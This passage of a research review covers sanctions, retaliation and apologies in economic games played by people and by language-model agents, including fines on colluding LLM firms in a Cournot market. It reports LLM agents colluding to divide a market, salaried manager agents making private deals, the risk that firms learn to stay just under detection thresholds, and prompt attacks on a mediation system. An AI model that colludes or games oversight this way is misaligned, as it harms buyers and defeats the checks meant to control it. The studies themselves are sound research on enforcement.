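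A firm that divides the market gains 356 dollars a round, and a 35 percent fine on its 1,800 dollars of profit would cost it 630 dollars. Within a single round, collusion stops paying once the chance of such a fine exceeds 56 percent. If the fine takes 100 percent of the profit, a 20 percent chance is enough.

Warnings and suspensions expired after a set time, but a fined firm had to earn relief. Two clean rounds in a row earned it a credit, which it could use to lower its fine by one level, and sustained good conduct restored full standing. The program gave no relief while one firm dominated a product, with the threshold set at the equivalent of a market share of about 77 percent.

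The graph let a fined firm recover its standing through clean rounds. Otherwise, a firm fined 100 percent of its profit would earn nothing whatever it produced, and would have no reason to stop colluding. In each round's prompt, firms saw their current status, any penalties and how many clean rounds they still needed. Johnson (2026), in *Deliberative Curation*, argues that sanctions on agents without memory must work as restrictions that the system enforces, because such agents may not know that they have been punished. Repeating a firm's status in every prompt is another way to address this problem. Johnson's protocol includes graduated sanctions, but his simulation never triggered them.

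### What enforcement changed

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues compared the graph with two alternatives, one with no rule and one with a written ban on collusion but no penalties. They rated collusion from 0 (no evidence) to 4 (severe), based on how far firms specialised and dominated each product. Each figure is an average of 15 runs.

| Firms | No rule | Written ban | Graph with penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
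| Both Grok-4 Fast | 3.20 | 2.40 | 1.53 |
| Both GPT-5 Mini | 2.93 | 3.60 | 2.07 |
| Both Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.80 | 2.73 | 1.93 |
| GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3.60 | 3.47 | 1.87 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok-4 Fast | 3.13 | 3.20 | 1.93 |
| Grok-4 Fast and GPT-5 Mini | 2.93 | 2.73 | 1.60 |

Severe collusion occurred in 50 percent of runs without a rule, 44.4 percent of runs with the written ban and 5.6 percent of runs with the graph. The written ban had no consistent effect, and collusion between two GPT-5 Mini firms was worse under the ban.

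It is less clear that the penalties caused the improvement. Unlike the written ban, the notices also gave firms regular feedback and advised them to diversify. A version with the same notices but no fines would separate the effect of the fines from that of the feedback and advice.

Across 90 runs, the program issued 303 warnings, 427 fines and 12 suspensions, so the penalties were more than a background threat. Firms used only 24 credits to regain good standing, so this route mattered little in practice, although other firms regained it in other ways. The main results do not include a version without these routes, so we cannot tell how much they helped.

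The collusion rating could also miss some harm to buyers. If each firm sold 30 units of each product, the price would be 70 dollars, as high as when they divide the market. Each firm would earn 1,500 dollars, more than from competing, but the rating would be 0 because neither firm specialises or dominates. The program also checked for firms whose output stayed too similar, so it might have flagged this, but the published results do not include prices.

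### Compared with punishment by peers

In peer punishment, the punisher gives up some of its own payoff. Under Ye and Steinhardt's rules, reporting is free and the platform pays for the checks. EscRepVote cost less than checking every report in 8 of 12 settings because it ignores many reports from unreliable agents. Detection in the Cournot program took almost no resources because it used simple statistical tests, but real regulators rarely have such complete data. *Incentive-Compatible Mechanisms for Norm Monitoring in Open Multi-Agent Systems* (Alechina, Halpern and colleagues, 2018) designs mechanisms that give agents an incentive to monitor one another when monitoring takes effort.

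These mechanisms can also be abused in different ways. A peer that punishes a cooperator gives up some of its own payoff, whereas a false report can remove an innocent agent without reducing the reporter's payoff, unless the mechanism checks reports and penalises false ones. In the Cournot market, firms cannot report each other, so they cannot make false accusations, but they might learn to stay just within the program's thresholds. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues acknowledge this risk but did not test it.

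Punished agents also have fewer ways to retaliate. A removed agent can no longer act, and the others do not know who reported it. Agents can still make threats, and some badly trained fishers proposed threatening to report competitors to gain leverage. A fined firm can flood its rival's market, but it cannot punish the program that fined it.

### A manager in a public goods game

Neither study used a standard public goods game. The marketing agents and chatbots competed for a limited reward, so one agent's gain was largely another's loss. In the Cournot market, the aim was to prevent cooperation. The results therefore do not show whether reports or fines would raise contributions to a common pot, or whether the gain would exceed the cost of the penalties.

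In *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker*, five agents played a public goods game for 20 rounds. One of them, the manager, could spend up to 10 tokens a round from its own payoff on punishment, at the usual 3-to-1 ratio. Without a manager, Grok 3 agents contributed something in 16 percent of their decisions, and Qwen Plus agents never did. With a manager, Grok agents contributed in every decision and Qwen agents in 56 to 76 percent.

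However, the groups with managers could also talk to one another, unlike the groups in this baseline. In a separate experiment without managers, talking alone brought Grok to 95 percent and Qwen to 62 percent. The manager's power to punish may therefore have added very little.

Concentrating that power in one agent also created a new opportunity for abuse. When the manager received a salary of 5 tokens a round, agents running on Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok began making private deals, which they had not made before. Elections let the other agents respond by replacing the manager, but groups running on a single model never did so in 27 elections.

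*Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies* (Ng and Shen, 2026) compared institutions over a longer period. Eighteen DeepSeek-V3 agents traded goods for 200 rounds under eight sets of rules, including a version of the governance graph and a court that acted on complaints. Mediation, in which a mediator completed or cancelled trades, held up best as the researchers added up to 16 programmed troublemakers. Ng and Shen then used language-model agents to attack the mediation system with increasingly refined prompts, but the best attack reduced honest agents' earnings by only 13.3 percent.

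## Whether punishment fades or turns into retaliation

Unlike a program that issues fines, a player who punishes another risks revenge, because the target is usually still in the game. The early human experiments largely hid this risk because players had only one chance to punish in each round and could not recognise their punishers in the next. When economists later let players retaliate, much of the benefit of punishment disappeared.

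### When the punished can answer

*Punishment and Counter-punishment in Public Goods Games* (Nikiforakis, 2004) added a stage after the punishment stage in Fehr and Gächter's ten-round game. Players learned how many punishment points each of the others had given them, and could then buy points against only those who had punished them. The table gives mean contributions out of 20 tokens.

| | No punishment | Punishment with counter-punishment | Punishment only (separate control groups) |
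|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed groups | 3.5 | 8.4 | 14.8 |
| Reshuffled groups | 3.6 | 5.0 | 10.4 |

(The working paper gives 3.8, but its three session averages imply 5.0.) The control groups also contributed more without punishment, at 6.4 and 6.9 tokens, so the last column somewhat overstates the damage. The trend over the rounds shows the damage more clearly. In fixed groups with counter-punishment, contributions fell from about 12 tokens at the start to about 3 in the last round, when the control groups were still contributing 12.5.

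Players in fixed groups retaliated after only 30 percent of sanctions, although 85 percent of those retaliations were at least as heavy as the original punishment. The risk of retaliation apparently made people punish less often. Those who did punish were no gentler, at 2.2 points per sanction compared with 1.7 in Fehr and Gächter's fixed groups. Punishment was also less effective, as only 30 percent of punished players contributed more in the next round, compared with 89 percent in the earlier experiment.

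In one group, three players contributed all 20 tokens for most of the game while the fourth never contributed more than 13. The three hardly punished, and from round 7 they cut their contributions substantially. In another group, one player assigned 77 punishment points without raising the others' contributions, and eventually contributed less too. In the published version, *Punishment and counter-punishment in public good games* (Nikiforakis, 2008), groups with counter-punishment earned less than groups that could not punish at all.

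### Revenge and the punishment of non-punishers

A second punishment stage can also help cooperation, because players can use it against those who failed to punish free riders, as Boyd and Richerson's moralists do. *Punishment, counterpunishment and sanction enforcement in a social dilemma experiment* (Denant-Boemont, Masclet and Noussair, 2007) separated this use from retaliation by changing what players knew. Its 120 participants played 20 rounds of the same game in fixed groups of four.

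| Punishment stages | What players learned before punishing again | Mean contribution | Points assigned per player per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | (No second stage) | 15.5 | 1.5 |
| Two | Who had punished others, but not who had punished them | 16.2 | 1.0 |
| Two | Who had punished whom | 10.6 | 1.0 |
| Two | Only who had punished them | 7.2 | 1.1 |
| Five | Who had punished whom | 9.9 | 4.1 |

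People punished non-punishers, who then punished more in the next round. But this raised contributions by only 0.7 to 3.4 tokens, and neither increase was statistically significant. The opportunity for revenge lowered contributions by 5.6 to 8.3 tokens. When players knew only who had punished them, the heavier punishers assigned about half a punishment point less in the next round for each point they received in reply.

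Earnings were even lower with five punishment stages. Average earnings were negative in the early rounds and never reached the 20 tokens each player would have had if nobody had contributed or punished. In one round, player A contributed 12 tokens and player D contributed nothing. A gave D 5 points, D replied with 1, A gave 3 more, D replied with 2, and A gave another 2. The ten points D received took away all 32.8 tokens it had earned before any punishment. A had earned 20.8 tokens, lost 30 percent of them to D's points and spent 15 on punishing. Counting only this exchange, both finished the round below zero.

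Such chains may be rare because people anticipate them. In *Altruistic punishment and the threat of feuds* (Nikiforakis and Engelmann, 2011), players' own actions determined the number of punishment stages. Participants recognised the threat of a feud and used strategies that prevented one. The same was generally true in *Feuds in the Laboratory*, where the main version of the game made it impossible to avoid revenge. A group without feuds may therefore be peaceful, or its members may be leaving free riders unpunished to avoid a feud.

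Playing more rounds may not solve this. In a later study of 30-round games, Engelmann and Nikiforakis cite evolutionary models in which punishment is less likely to raise group earnings, even in the long run, when players have many ways to punish and retaliate. Punishment did raise earnings in Gächter, Renner and Sefton's 50-round game, but players there did not have that range of options.

### What a feud requires

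Even a vengeful player cannot carry on a feud unless it knows who punished it, can identify that player again, remembers the punishment and has a later chance to respond.

Players can retaliate as long as identities last until the punished player has a chance to respond. Nikiforakis reshuffled players' labels every round, as did Denant-Boemont and colleagues, but players could still retaliate within the round. Most language-model experiments have only one punishment stage per round, so their agents can retaliate only if they recognise one another in the next round.

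| Experiment | Stable identities | Knowledge of who punished whom | Memory | Later chance to respond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues | No, numbers reshuffled | No | Five rounds | Yes, but not against a known punisher |
| Teo | No, contributions anonymous | No | Contributions, not punishments | Yes, but not against a known punisher |
| Vallinder and Hughes | Yes, within a game | No | Nothing about how others treated the donor | Almost never |
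| Ye and Steinhardt | Yes | No, reports anonymous | Which agents were removed | Not for removed agents |
| Madmoun and Lahlou | Yes | Prompts list all players' punishments | Earlier rounds | Yes |
| *CoopEval*, repeated games | Yes | Yes, from others' moves | Three rounds | Yes, but only by defecting |

The absence of feuds in the first four experiments doesn't show whether the models are inclined to retaliate, and neither do Teo's near-zero correlations for retaliation. The table omits Bin Tareaf's experiment because it is unclear what information his agents had about their punishment.

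Madmoun and Lahlou's mixed groups come closest to a setting in which agents could feud by paying to punish each other. The Mixtral agent that spared a low contributor to avoid a cycle of retaliation behaved much as people do in the human experiments. The heavily punished Qwen agent responded by contributing nothing in the last round instead of paying to punish. These two examples don't show how often agents retaliated.

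None of the language-model experiments described so far included a stage in which punished agents could retaliate. The Diner's Dilemma had a second round of scolding, but moralists used it to scold agents that had not scolded others. Adapting Nikiforakis's experiment to language models would require only one more prompt per round, listing who had punished the agent and by how much.

### A staged betrayal

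Two studies from 2026 test retaliation more directly, in games between two agents and without paid punishment. Yao, Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games*, used a Cournot market with agents running on Google's Gemini Pro. If an agent produces x units and the two together produce X, its profit is

x(15 − X)

When both agents produce 5 units, each earns 25 and neither can gain by changing its output alone. When both produce 3.75, each earns 28.1. The agents started at 5 and gradually reached 3.75 by round 5.

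In round 6, the software raised one firm's output to 5.625 units, the most profitable quantity against a rival producing 3.75. The other firm's agent responded with 5 units. In the next round, the software cut the first firm's output to 2.5 units as a kind of apology, and the other firm's agent went back to 3.75. Yao and colleagues describe this as retaliation followed by forgiveness. The profit formula shows what each possible response would have earned.

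| Agent's output | Agent's profit | Offender's profit |
|---|---|---|
| 3.75 (keep cooperating) | 21.1 | 31.6 |
| 4.69 (most profitable response) | 22.0 | 26.4 |
| 5.00 (actual response) | 21.9 | 24.6 |

By withdrawing cooperation, the agent lowered the offender's payoff by 7 points and raised its own by 0.8, compared with continuing to cooperate. Withdrawing was therefore profitable anyway, and only the final increase from 4.69 to 5 units reduced the agent's own profit, by about 0.1. Even that increase may not have been meant as punishment, since the agent had also started at 5 units.

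Forgiving reduced the agent's earnings more. Against a rival producing 2.5 units, the agent could have earned 39.1 by producing 6.25, but it earned only 32.8.

Yao and colleagues do not report how many times they repeated this test. The firms were supposed to choose simultaneously, yet the paper pairs each response with the move that provoked it, so the timing is unclear. The prompt printed for the paper's other game included an instruction to punish exploitation. If the Cournot agents had a similar instruction, they may only have been following it. Because the software controlled the offender, the test also could not show whether two agents would have kept retaliating against each other.

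The agents' restraint also depended on how many rounds remained. In an undisturbed game, one agent raised its output to 4.5 units in round 9, and output reached 5.25 in the final round, the most profitable response to 4.5. Yao and colleagues' model of the agents' reasoning includes no punishment in the last round, when it can no longer influence anyone, although people often punish even then.

### Apologies and compensation

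Ufeoshi, Di Stefano and colleagues (2026), in *From Apology to Action*, studied attempts to repair cooperation. They gave two copies of the same model a scripted outcome for a prisoner's dilemma round. Each copy decided whether to apologise, saw whether the other had apologised, and then chose whether to cooperate in the next round. The models were Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Mistral Large 3. The table covers cases in which one copy had exploited the other and then apologised.

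| Model | Offender cooperates next | Victim cooperates next |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 73% | 76% |
| GPT-5.5 | 96% | 66% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99% | 46% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 48% | 21% |

Victims running on GPT-5.5 defected about a third of the time, and those running on Gemini more than half. This looks more like getting even than general selfishness, because both models almost always cooperated after the two copies had defected on each other. When one player exploited the other, the victim received 10 penalty points and the offender none, so if the victim then defected once while the offender cooperated, each would have 10 points over the two rounds.

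In a second experiment, agents that apologized could also compensate the victim by taking over some of its penalty points. After exploiting the other copy, GPT-5.5 offered compensation in 29 of 30 trials and Gemini in 8 of 30. All 37 offers were followed by mutual cooperation. Gemini offered 5 points on average, which would leave both sides with equal penalties. These results fit the idea that victims defected to equalize the penalties, but the agents chose whether to offer compensation, so the comparison does not show that compensation caused the cooperation.

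Compensation did not work for every model. Mistral offered it in all 30 trials, but the victim cooperated in only one. Claude's offers led to mutual cooperation in 3 of 14 trials, compared with 9 of 16 when it apologised without compensation.

After exploiting its opponent, Claude apologised about 70 percent of the time if both sides had apologised in the previous round, but only 23 percent of the time if only Claude had. Some apparent retaliation may have been confusion. In one exchange, Claude proposed cooperating but named the option that meant defection, and both copies of Claude then chose it.

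Each scenario was independent and ended after one further choice. The compensation changed the penalties shown to the agents but did not affect any later score. The experiment therefore shows how current models respond immediately after a defection, but not whether repeated rounds would lead to lasting cooperation or continued retaliation.

### Two ways for punishment to fade

Punishment can become rarer because everyone cooperates or because no agent will give up part of its own payoff to punish. Contribution levels help show which has happened.

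Nikiforakis compared his fixed groups with Fehr and Gächter's. In Fehr and Gächter's experiment, punishment fell to about 0.6 sanctions per player per round as contributions rose to 18.2 tokens. In his, it fell below 0.25 while contributions dropped to about 3. By the end, players were withholding less than 2 tokens each in the earlier experiment and about 17 in his, so the earlier groups imposed more than 20 times as many sanctions per token withheld.

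Total punishment can fall because agents fall short less often or because they stop punishing those who do. To tell which happened in a language-model experiment, researchers need each agent's contribution and the punishment it received from every other agent in each round. Suppose an agent that contributes 10 tokens less than the others receives 5 punishment points in round 2. If the same shortfall still brings 5 points in round 9, agents are as willing to punish as before, even if the total has dropped, but if it brings none, they have stopped punishing it.

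Averages over a whole run don't show whether punishment faded or turned into retaliation. Bin Tareaf's median of 2.5 tokens spent on punishment per agent per round could reflect steady punishment or a burst that faded. The GPT-4o populations in Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues' game barely punished, and full cooperation can't explain this because their agents withheld about 6 tokens on average. Punishment in those populations may have been low throughout rather than fading.

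When every agent contributes fully, even complete records can't show whether the others would still punish a defector, so the experimenter has to introduce one. Muralidharan, Kwak and An (2026), in *Behavior is Not Enough*, did something similar with GPT-4o-mini and three open-weight models of 7 or 8 billion parameters. Twelve agents played a public goods game in groups of four. In some versions, they rated one another after each round, and the ratings affected who played with whom and could eventually get an agent excluded.

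In round 10 or 20, the researchers replaced four of the twelve agents with new ones whose prompts set a standard of contribution half as high as the prevailing one. The gap between the newcomers and the others narrowed over the next five rounds, but it nearly disappeared only when the replacement came in round 20. This shows that established groups can absorb less cooperative members. It doesn't show whether they would still pay to punish them, because the agents did not have that option.

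### When the threat is removed

Cooperation that depends on punishment should decline once punishment is removed. Three of Nikiforakis's fixed groups played ten rounds with punishment and counter-punishment, then ten without either. Their average contribution fell from 7.7 tokens to 2.3, and almost nobody contributed in the final round. The most cooperative group's average fell from 13.0 tokens to 4.5, and its members contributed nothing in the final round. Groups that played without punishment first averaged 4.8 tokens in those rounds, so playing with punishment first did not appear to create a lasting habit of contributing. With only three groups in each order, this evidence is only suggestive.

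None of the language-model experiments described so far switched punishment off partway through a run. Muralidharan and colleagues compared separate runs with and without a form of partner choice, in which ratings affected future groups. When agents were also asked each round what others typically contributed and what they ought to contribute, adding the ratings raised contributions significantly only for GPT-4o-mini, by 0.7 of a possible 10 tokens. The other three models contributed about as much without the ratings, so removing them would probably have changed those models' contributions little.

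A test with paid punishment would have to continue after the punishment stage for more rounds than the agents' record covers. With a five-round record, agents would still see punishments for several rounds after that stage ended, and might go on behaving as if they could still be punished. From the sixth round after it ended, the record would show recent contributions but no punishments. If agents still contributed then, they might be copying their own earlier contributions, as the o3-mini agents did when they repeated a contribution of 10 tokens for 15 rounds.
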